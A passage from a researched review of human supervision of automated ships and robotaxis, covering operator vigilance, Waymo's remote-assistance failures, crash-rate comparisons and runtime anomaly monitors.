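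Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares examined 100 studies in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) and found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They propose software that estimates how busy or tired the operator is and adjusts the amount of explanation, since a person with 20 seconds to act can't read much.

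An alarm alerts the supervisor to a problem but may not make clear what is wrong. In the survey of captains, 37 people rated how well they had been informed of their most stressful emergency. The officer's briefing had been effective according to 27 of them, while 18 said the same of the bridge alarms and 11 said the alarms had been ineffective. Remote operators would depend more on alarms than these captains did, because nobody aboard could brief them.

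Too many alarms cause a different problem. In March 2019, the generators on the cruise ship Viking Sky registered 18 low-oil alarms between five and nine in the morning, all of which cleared within seconds. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) gives a probable account of what followed. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast, the automation shut down the generators to protect them from damage, and the ship lost all power. It drifted to within about a ship's length of the rocks before the crew restarted the engines. Nobody aboard had had a chance to make the system put saving the ship ahead of protecting the generators.

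Porathe suggests a single screen that opens when the alarm goes off and contains only what the operator needs to act. It would show the type of danger, the weather, the software's plan and some alternatives, with a timer counting down until the ship carries out the plan. The operator could choose another option with a click. The ship would always have a plan and would never just hand control to someone unprepared. Porathe had not tested the 2021 version with users.

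He also identifies its main weakness. If the software doesn't detect a problem, no screen appears, and if it misdiagnoses the problem, the screen shows the wrong information and wastes the operator's time. Many unforeseen events would probably cause one of these failures.

**Training and practice.** Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams for the operation of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, used interviews to develop principles for design and training. The principles cover what operators should expect from the automation and how they should handle faults and recover the vessel. The strongest measured evidence that practice helps comes from drivers, who took over from the automation faster when they had already done so once. They may have been faster only because they were expecting it.

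Bainbridge's argument implies that supervisors of very reliable systems need the most training, because their job gives them so little practice. Regular simulator drills could provide some of that practice, as they do for airline pilots. Porathe doubts that remote operators could stay skilled enough to manoeuvre a ship entirely by hand, and suggests simpler controls, such as setting a heading and speed or dragging the route on a chart. These controls would make it easier to take over, but only while the ship's own steering software still worked.

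**Limits on the number of ships.** The European research project MUNIN, which ran in the 2010s, envisaged one operator supervising six ships on the open ocean, fewer ships in busy waters and probably only one during mooring. Porathe would combine these tasks in each shift to give the operator some variety. The ship's software would also track how quickly its operator could respond, and would send requests for help earlier if the operator had several ships to watch.

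One operator may be able to supervise six ships if the ships need help at unrelated times. Suppose each ship needs ten minutes of help a day, at random times. When one ship needs help, the chance that the operator is already busy with one of the other five is about 50 minutes out of 1,440, or 3.5%. But a storm or satellite jamming could affect all six ships at once, and then this estimate would no longer apply. A remote operations centre would need spare staff, or ships that can stay safe without help while they wait.

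There is little experimental support for having one person supervise six ships. In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, performance was already worse at three. A Dutch trial compared people who monitored one, three or six vessels, but it had only 13 participants, or about four per group, so only a very large difference would have stood out. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one person can supervise several vessels acceptably in realistic conditions.

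*Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* lists switching between ships among the main difficulties for remote operators, along with fatigue from watching many screens, floods of alarms and unreliable connections. Operators ashore also lose the physical sensations, such as vibration and the roll of the deck, that a crew uses to judge how the ship is behaving.

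Because idle people's attention wanders, designers could give supervisors a small side task. *Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation* suggests that this may help remote train operators stay attentive and make the job more satisfying. It also recommends giving priority to helping operators understand the first moments after a takeover request. A side task could lead supervisors to rely too much on the automation, as Parasuraman's participants did when they had other things to do. The task would have to be easy to drop, and should preferably relate to the ship.

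### From half an hour in a simulator to a night watch

The longest monitoring period in the Norwegian experiment by Veitch and colleagues was 30 minutes. A watch at sea commonly lasts four hours, and nothing may happen for most of it. The small effect of monitoring time in the experiment is therefore weak evidence against the MAIB's claim that under-stimulated people monitor poorly. Mackworth's observers missed more of the double jumps after the first half-hour, and the experiment's longer sessions ended at that point.

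People in simulators also know that something is going to go wrong. In the Norwegian experiment, everyone had two events in one session, whereas captains who had ever received an emergency call to the bridge reported an average of about 11 in their careers. This difference probably makes simulator results too optimistic. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search for objects in cluttered pictures in a laboratory, people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

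Other differences should make real crews better supervisors than the people in these experiments. The deck officers in the fjord had never worked with that system, and months of experience might have taught them which of its plans to distrust. A real crew also has more at stake than a volunteer in a laboratory. It's difficult to estimate how much experience or higher stakes would help.

Boredom seems to impair people's responses to alerts less than it impairs their ability to notice problems unaided. On a German motorway, researchers drove 31 people around until many were drowsy and then asked them to take over. Drowsiness had no statistically significant effect on takeover times. However, these drivers had a signal to rouse them. An unforeseen event may produce no signal, so a drowsy supervisor would have to notice it unaided.

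The experiments are also too small to measure rare failures. If supervisors miss 1 problem in 100, a trial with 32 takeovers has a 72% chance of recording no misses. A trial that size can show that supervising three ships is harder than supervising one, but it can't measure the miss rate accurately enough to use in the calculation for two checkers.

Remote operations centres could test their supervisors the way airports test baggage screeners. Airport X-ray machines occasionally insert a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary bag, record whether the screener notices, and then reveal that it was a test. A control centre could add recorded or simulated traffic to a supervisor's screen during normal shifts, including at the end of long, quiet ones. The test traffic would have to stay out of the ship's own navigation software, and the system would have to remove it immediately if a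 real problem arose. Over a year, a centre could collect thousands of results from supervisors who were bored, tired and not expecting anything. To measure the joint miss rate, which is how often the software and the supervisor both miss a hazard, the tests should include the kinds of boats and hazards that the centre's software has failed to detect.

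## What driverless taxi fleets record when something unexpected happens

Driverless taxis avoid part of the vigilance problem because their remote staff answer questions from the cars instead of watching a screen for hours in case something goes wrong. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, somebody is free to answer, and the answer is right. Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator in the US, has had public failures of all three kinds since late 2025, although its crash record compares well with that of human drivers.

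### How a Waymo car asks for help

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators about their remote staff. Senator Markey's office (2026) published the replies, and Waymo's letter describes its system in some detail.

A car requests human help when its software encounters an ambiguous situation, even if it could probably get through alone. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of traffic cones in an unusual arrangement, which might mean a lane has shifted or closed. The car sends a question, and Waymo's system assigns it to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of request. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the footage.

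The agent then answers the question or suggests a path. The software compares the suggestion with what the sensors detect at that moment, and can follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits before taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. Afterwards the agent returns to a pool and may next help a car in another city.

Waymo told the senator that the software resolves a "vast majority" of its questions before an agent replies. Agents don't monitor cars that have not sent a request, and they cannot steer, brake or accelerate the cars, with one exception. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can make it move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had done this only in training.

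A short network delay matters less to agents than it would to a remote driver, because agents don't drive. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 2 to 3.5 metres. The average wait, including the time the agent needs to look at the scene and reply, is "a matter of seconds". The senator also asked for the worst case, but Waymo did not give it.

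Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. About half of the agents are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. A more senior US team deals with collisions and the police.

Waymo treats the number of requests as a trade secret, and the staffing figures give only a loose upper limit. The fleet covers about 400 miles a minute. The 70 agents, if always busy, could answer one request for every 6 miles of driving if each answer took a minute, or one per mile if each took ten seconds. The actual request rate could be far lower.

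### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Dark traffic lights are rare, but Waymo had anticipated them, and its cars already had a rule to treat such junctions as four-way stops. Sometimes, however, a car also sent an agent a request to confirm that this was right.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but so many sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

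Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. A simple calculation shows how quickly the requests can overwhelm the staff.

Suppose 3,000 cars share 70 agents, each request takes an agent one minute, and a car stands still until it gets an answer. If each moving car sends a request every 100 minutes, about 30 requests arrive per minute and keep about 30 agents busy. The other 40 are free, so hardly any car has to queue.

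Now suppose that each moving car sends a request every 20 minutes, five times as often. At first, 3,000 cars send 150 requests a minute, but the agents can answer only 70. The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 70 requests a minute:

moving cars × 1/20 = 70

moving cars = 1,400

The other 1,600 cars are stuck. Agents are helping 70 of them, and 1,530 are waiting. Since 70 cars get an answer each minute, the average car stands still for 1,600/70, or about 23 minutes. The jam grows to 800 cars within about 15 minutes.

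| Requests per moving car | Agents | Cars moving | Cars waiting or being helped | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 100 minutes | 70 | 2,970 | 30 | 1 minute |
| One every 20 minutes | 70 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 23 minutes |
| One every 20 minutes | 140 | 2,800 | 200 | 1.4 minutes |
| One every 40 minutes | 70 | 2,800 | 200 | 2.9 minutes |

In this example, the agents keep up until requests reach about 2.4 times their normal rate. Beyond that, stopped cars accumulate. Doubling the agents or halving the requests would leave only about 200 cars stopped, but no company can find and train 70 more agents during a blackout.

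Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It announced a software update that would tell its cars about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update makes another jam less likely, but it also removes some human checks. To know whether those checks were useful, Waymo would have to count how often agents disagreed with a car that was about to cross.

The example differs from what happened that Saturday, when only one of Waymo's cities lost power and many cars probably resolved their own requests while they waited. But it also leaves out the effect of cars blocking one another, which Bryant Walker Smith, who writes about the law of automated driving, noticed in pictures of the jams. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays even longer than a shortage of agents would. For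 example, if agents answer the oldest request first, they may spend time on a car that is boxed in while the car in front of it waits.

Zoox, another robotaxi operator, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can add staff, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of available taxis. These measures could stop a backlog from growing if Zoox acts early enough, but taking a taxi out of service doesn't help much if it is already stuck at a junction.

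Smith also questions whether the waiting cars qualify as level 4. A level 4 car should be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. He argues that if a car just pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, level 3 may be a more accurate description. He wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

A wider power cut could also take down the mobile networks. Waymo says a car that loses contact with its agents can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, but hundreds of cars might then be looking for kerb space in the same few streets.

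### A wrong answer about a school bus

In the blackout there were too few agents. In Austin, Texas, three weeks later, an agent was available but gave the wrong answer.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with two lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

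Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied, so the human drivers on that road did no better. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered "No".

Waymo's software can reject an agent's advice, but this safeguard works best when the sensors can detect a conflict, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. In this case, the road ahead may have been clear. The software had referred the signals to the agent because it could not interpret them confidently, so it had little basis for rejecting the agent's advice.

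A different rule could have made the mistake harmless. Waiting behind a bus that isn't loading delays the car by a few seconds or minutes, but passing a bus that is loading could kill a child. The software could therefore require stronger evidence, such as a clear view of the stop arms folding in, before driving on than before staying put, whatever the agent says. A second agent could also check the answer, although both might misread the same poor video.

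Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. That may help the agent, but another could still make the same mistake.

Waymo had already recalled its cars for passing school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo found a software problem that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then carry on. It updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. The Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after the update.

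In an email dated 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo about 19 documented incidents in Austin. The school district wanted the company to stop operating when children were getting on and off buses, and NHTSA asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to. On 10 December Waymo told NHTSA it was recalling 3,067 cars. The recall was a software update, so the cars did not have to go to a workshop.

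The January incident would have looked from the bus just like the defect Waymo had already found, because the car stopped and then drove past. But this time the agent's answer played a part, and changing the car's software alone might not prevent that. A count of the earlier incidents that also involved an agent would be useful.

Another Waymo car passed a loading school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On 9 November NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

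That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation, and schools were closed for part of that time. A better measure would be how often Waymo's cars met a loading school bus and the share of those times that they stayed stopped. Waymo could probably calculate this from its cars' recordings.

### Freeway lanes closed for construction

A car that misinterprets a situation without detecting any uncertainty won't request help. This seems to have happened in freeway construction zones, although the public accounts don't establish whether any of the cars requested help.

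Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo paused its freeway service and in June recalled all 3,871 cars in its fleet. The company attributed the problem in its recall filing to the software "failing to recognize the construction zone", giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

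Passenger Elliot Slade described such a ride in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). He said there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. It eventually pulled off the freeway into a residential area.

Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that crews could clear debris. Several officers had to block it with their vehicles.

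On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also called them "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

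Waymo's engineers had foreseen roadworks. The company used them to explain remote assistance in 2024 and had just issued a recall to improve how its cars handled them. The repeat suggests that even a familiar category is hard to cover completely. Crews place their cones, signs and lorries differently at each site, so a fix that works for the layouts in one set of recordings may fail at the next site.

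Remote assistants also have less time to help on a freeway. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, so an answer that arrives after "a matter of seconds" may come when the car is already among the cones. A person watching the video continuously might have seen the closure coming. But Waymo would need thousands of people to watch its cars continuously, and they would have the same trouble staying alert as other supervisors.

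### When somebody has to move the car

Remote advice does not always move a car that is blocking the road. During a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance until a police officer got in and drove it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). By the end of 2025, Waymo had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. Smith argues that emergency services in cities such as Austin and San Francisco are effectively subsidising the companies with this work.

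Tesla told Senator Markey that its remote staff may drive the car in such cases as a last resort, starting from a standstill and never exceeding 10 miles per hour. This could free a blocked street faster than waiting for somebody to arrive, as long as the connection is good and the remote driver can see all round the car. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, argues for excluding remote driving altogether, so that nobody who breaks into the system can steer a lorry.

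| Operator | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Network delay given to Senator Markey |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool for reaching the shoulder | Median of 150 ms (US) or 250 ms (abroad), one way |
| Tesla | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | None |
| May Mobility | No | Generally 100–140 ms |
| Nuro | No | "A few hundred milliseconds" |
| Zoox | No | None |
| Motional | No | None |
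| Aurora | No | None |

The delays are not directly comparable, since the companies may have measured different parts of the signal's trip between car and agent. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that each operator seems to decide for itself how much delay is safe. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use actual remote driving, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

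Moving a stopped car can also be a mistake. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over and stopped with her underneath. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The taxi therefore tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

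Pulling over was the car's fallback, and it would have been reasonable after a minor knock to the side. But Cruise's engineers had made it depend on how the software classified the collision, without a reliable check for a person under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after such a crash. California had already suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

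Waymo's cars should also pull over after a collision, whether or not an agent has confirmed it. In January 2026 one of them braked but hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB found that the car stopped in its lane and the child walked to the kerb. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road, so a person had time to look at the scene before the car moved again.

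### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Despite these incidents, the best available comparisons strongly suggest that driverless taxis are less dangerous than ordinary cars. A peer-reviewed study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

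The researchers counted crashes from the reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, they used police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas. They left out freeways because the taxis had driven mainly on city streets. They also adjusted the human figures for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and for the taxis spending more of their time in busy districts than human drivers do.

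Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 96% fewer injury-causing collisions between vehicles at junctions. Small errors in the benchmark are unlikely to explain differences this large. Waymo has since claimed 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles, and Potter reports a more recent company figure of 95%.

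The comparison has several limits. Waymo's own staff did the study, although outsiders can check the crash reports. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Results from city streets are weak evidence about safety on freeways, where the construction-zone incidents occurred. The study also measured the whole service, including the remote agents, so it can't show how safe the cars would be without them.

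Unforeseen events are so rare that a driverless fleet can handle them badly and still have a low overall crash rate. Suppose human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles and the fleet has 0.6, which is 80% fewer. Suppose also that the fleet meets one unforeseen event per million miles, and one in ten of these ends in an injury crash. Those events account for only 0.1 of the 0.6. If the proportion doubled to one in five, the fleet's rate would rise to 0.7, which is still 77% lower than the human rate.

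Many failures don't appear in the crash rate. The car that passed the school bus on 12 January hit nobody, and neither did the cars that entered the closed lanes on Route 101. A car that blocks an ambulance can also cause a death without a collision.

Fleet operators can therefore reasonably claim that their cars prevent many ordinary crashes, such as those caused by speeding or distraction. The figures that support this claim are weak evidence about how the cars handle a situation nobody planned for.

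### What the records leave out

None of the seven operators gave Senator Markey the number of requests per mile. Motional came closest to publishing a breakdown. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting past unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by 2026. Motional credits better software, which is plausible, but the share could also have fallen because requests about other problems increased. For example, 90 obstacle requests would make up 90% of 100 total requests but only 6% of 1,500.

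The operators also disclose little about wrong answers from remote agents. Motional reported no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, while Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential. The agent's mistake in Austin became public under unusual circumstances, since the bus had cameras that film passing traffic and the NTSB was already monitoring such incidents. A similar mistake at a construction site might leave no record outside the company.

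Companies can also leave facts out of the reports they have to file. Cruise later admitted that its report to NHTSA about the October 2023 crash had not mentioned that the car dragged the pedestrian. Waymo and Zoox say they don't ask NHTSA to keep their written descriptions of crashes confidential, which makes such omissions easier to detect.

Successes are mostly missing from the public record too. If a car handled something new well, the passenger may not have noticed, and the company had no duty to report it. Waymo did publish a rare count of successes, the 7,000 dark traffic signals its cars got through, but it did not say at how many other junctions they got stuck.

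Much of the missing information probably exists already. Waymo logs every exchange between an agent and a car, and checks a sample for quality. From these logs it could publish the number of requests per million miles, the share of answers that reviewers judged wrong, and how often the software rejected an agent's advice. It could also publish how often someone had to go and move a car. A regulator could ask every operator for the same figures, using one set of definitions.

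Requests for help that cars should have sent but didn't are much harder to count, because they leave no entry in the log. Reviewers could watch random footage from drives in which the car sent no request, but at one missed request per million miles, they would have to watch about 40,000 hours of city driving to find one. They could search more efficiently by starting from outside records of unusual events, such as road-closure permits, fire calls and police logs, and checking what every nearby taxi did.

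## Tests of whether machines notice the unforeseen

A driverless taxi can enter a construction zone without requesting help if its software detects no uncertainty. A **runtime monitor** is separate software that checks the automation as it runs and raises an alert when something looks wrong. It might compare two measurements that should agree, calculate how much an image differs from the training data, or ask a language model whether a scene is dangerous. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly on recordings and in simulators.

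### Comparing measurements that should agree

A consistency check takes two values for the same quantity, such as a ship's position from satellites and from radar, and subtracts one from the other. Some difference is normal because no instrument is exact, so the alarm sounds only when the gap is too large for ordinary errors to explain:

Alarm if |measurement A − measurement B| > 3σ

Here σ (sigma) is the standard error of the difference, roughly its typical size when nothing is wrong. If the errors follow a bell curve, the difference exceeds three sigma in a healthy system about 0.27% of the time.

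Suppose a ship's displayed position drifts from its true position at half a knot, as the Royal Majesty's did, and software compares the displayed position with an independent fix. If σ is 250 metres, the alarm limit is 750 metres. Half a knot is 15.4 metres a minute, so the gap reaches the limit after about 49 minutes.

The check can detect a fault that nobody foresaw, because different causes, such as a loose cable, a jammed signal or a programming mistake, can all produce the same gap. But the fault has to change something the software compares, so the check would miss a burning boat beside the channel, which doesn't affect the ship's position.

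The check also fails if both sources share a fault. Suppose they have the same error e, plus small errors a and b of their own:

(true position + e + a) − (true position + e + b) = a − b

If two position readings share an error, comparing them will not reveal it, however large it is. This happened on the Royal Majesty. Bhatti and Humphreys point out in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that a second satellite receiver does not protect against a false signal.

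Dead reckoning doesn't use satellites, but ocean currents make it inexact. Bhatti and Humphreys showed that an attacker can disguise a false satellite signal as the effect of a slowly changing current. In a field experiment in the Mediterranean, they took control of a 65-metre yacht. They concluded that even the best combination of compass, speed log and a model of the ship's motion could not reliably detect a subtle attack before the position error became dangerous.

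One difficulty is choosing how often to restart dead reckoning from the latest satellite position, because each restart copies any satellite error into the new estimate. If the satellite position drifts at half a knot and dead reckoning restarts every ten minutes, the gap between the two positions never exceeds 154 metres, so an alarm set at 750 metres would never sound. A longer interval lets the gap grow, but an ordinary current could then produce a gap just as large.

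Near a coast, radar can provide a more independent check. In *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection*, Dagdilelis, Blanke and colleagues (2022) describe software that matches radar echoes from the shoreline with the chart, then uses buoys to refine the position. They tested it on recordings from sea trials in Denmark, to which they added false satellite positions.

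Their alarm calculates how likely a series of recent gaps would be if the errors were normal, and how likely if something had changed. This can reveal a small but persistent error. The average of 25 independent gaps, for example, has a standard error of 250/√25, or 50 metres, so the three-sigma limit falls from 750 metres to 150. Detection still took several minutes in one simulated run. The method also needs land or buoys within radar range, and Bhatti and Humphreys warn that radar echoes often line up poorly with charts even in normal conditions, partly because the tide moves the shoreline.

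Comparing several ships can help rule out a fault on one of them. In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) searched worldwide AIS reports for jumps in position that no ship could make. They kept an event only if several vessels jumped from one area to another in a similar way. They found recurring patterns in the Baltic, the Black Sea and elsewhere, although some ordinary data errors still passed the filters in busy waters. This method would probably miss a slow drift, because it would not produce a jump.

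### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

Consistency checks work well for positions and speeds, but a camera image has no single number to compare. Monitors for machine-learning software often test whether an input is **out-of-distribution**, meaning unlike the data the system was trained on.

An input can be unfamiliar even when the vehicle is within its operational design domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs as an example. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car designed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the car's software may have had too few pictures to learn the sign. Even with enough pictures, the software may fail to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it.

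To measure unfamiliarity, a monitor can use the list of numbers that a neural network produces for each image, called an *embedding*. Similar images usually have similar embeddings. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new embedding is from the normal ones, allowing for how much each number usually varies. For two uncorrelated numbers, x and y, it is:

D = √[((x − average x)/spread of x)² + ((y − average y)/spread of y)²]

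Suppose x is 3 units from its average with a normal spread of 1, and y is 4 units from its average with a normal spread of 2. Then D = √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. Although y is further from its average, it adds less to D because it normally varies more. Christensen and colleagues instead compare the angles between embeddings. In a small test, their ship monitor caught every synthetic hazard and wrongly flagged about 4% of normal images.

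Another method is to train several models on the same task and measure how much their answers differ. If five models estimate the probability that an object is a boat as 0.94, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.97, they largely agree, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. If their estimates are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, the standard deviation is about 0.30, and the monitor can raise an alert. But models trained on the same pictures may all make the same mistake with high confidence, much as two satellite receivers can accept the same false signal.

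Researchers judge these monitors mainly by three numbers:

- Detection rate (or recall) = anomalies flagged / all anomalies
- False-alarm rate = normal inputs flagged / all normal inputs
- Precision = anomalies flagged / all inputs flagged

A more sensitive threshold catches more anomalies but causes more false alarms. Researchers often choose the threshold that lets 95% of normal inputs pass, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% on that data. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, they use the *area under the curve*, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

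A score near 1 can be misleading. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to separate clean roads from damaged ones, and it scored almost exactly 1. But the photographs of clean and damaged roads came from separate collections, taken with different cameras. As the researchers acknowledge, the detector had probably learned to tell the collections apart, which wouldn't help a car with a single camera.

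How quickly a monitor raises an alarm also matters over a whole journey. *Progress Probes* (2026), which tests monitors for robots, counts a successful run as a false alarm if the monitor goes off at any point during it. It also measures the average time until the alarm in failed runs. That average excludes failures the monitor never flags, so a monitor could appear fast because it misses the difficult cases.

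### Asking a language model about the scene

Some dangerous scenes contain only familiar objects. Tesla cars have reacted to switched-off traffic lights on the back of a truck as if they were working signals, even though the camera had detected the lights and the truck correctly. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such cases *semantic anomalies* and proposes using a language model to detect them.

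One monitor for automated cars uses an object detector to list what the camera sees in short descriptions, such as "a traffic light on a truck". A language model then reasons through the list to decide whether anything on it could make the car behave wrongly. In tests in a driving simulator, the monitor checked the scene twice a second. The anomalies included stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and objects such as an elephant beside the road.

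The monitor caught 92% of the 50 anomalies and raised a false alarm on 22% of the 1,585 normal checks. Mahalanobis distance caught 48% of the anomalies, and SCOD, a method that estimates how uncertain the object detector should be, caught 30%. When the researchers gave the language model correct descriptions from the simulator, it caught every anomaly and its false alarm rate fell to 8%, so most of its earlier mistakes had come from the object detector.

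The 92% detection rate is less impressive than it looks because a single alert at any time while an anomaly was in view counted as a detection, while each false alarm counted separately. If an anomaly stayed in view for five seconds, or ten checks, a monitor that fired at random on 22% of checks would catch it with probability 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%. The language model wasn't simply guessing, since it did much better than chance with correct descriptions, but a fair comparison would count detections and false alarms over the same length of time.

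The other methods were still useful for catching the object detector's own mistakes. SCOD flagged 80% of these errors, though with many false alarms, while the language model flagged only 9%. The language model had no access to the image, so it could not correct a wrong description.

A **vision-language model**, trained on images and text, can examine a picture directly. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) asked more than 30 such models whether the traffic scene in a photograph was anomalous. On 100 real photographs, half of them anomalous, GPT-5 caught 77% of the anomalies and took an average of 29 seconds per image. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 70% and took 25 seconds.

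Brusnicki and colleagues got better results by having a model describe the street, the signs and barriers, the moving objects and the weather separately before it judged the whole scene. With this method and tuned prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 90% of the anomalies, up from 62%, but it needed five queries and about 18 seconds.

The researchers then used their method to label thousands of photographs, with partial human review, and trained a much smaller model on them. In a balanced test of 1,020 photographs, the small model caught 90.8% of the anomalies and took 0.08 seconds per photograph. Its overall accuracy of 93.8% implies that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the normal scenes. However, a model had drafted the labels for both the training and the test photographs. If the human reviewers missed some of its mistakes, the small model could have learned those mistakes and been marked correct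 for repeating them.

Detecting hazards in video is harder. Runwal and colleagues used an NVIDIA vision-language model to check five-second windows of practice clips for the UK driving test. It took about half a second per window and caught 77% of the hazards, but it also flagged 84 of the 180 normal windows, so only 38% of its alarms were correct.

A compressed version of the same model had a precision of 83% on still photographs of roads, but 79% of those photographs showed damage, so a program that flagged every one would have had a precision of 79%. On video, the same compression reduced the share of hazards the model caught to 11%. A developer who tested it only on photographs could therefore have installed a monitor that missed most hazards.

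*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that checks whether a car's action suits the scene. The model predicts from part of a video clip whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait, then compares that prediction with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, it caught 77% of the wrong actions, compared with 54% for a model that judged the video in one step.

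The median delay was 47 seconds in a nearly identical version of the test. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 630 metres in that time, so the method is far too slow to prevent a crash. A ship at 12 knots travels about 290 metres, and the delay might be acceptable in open water if the danger is several minutes away.

| Monitor | Test | Anomalies caught | Normal cases wrongly flagged | Time |
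|---|---|---|---|---|
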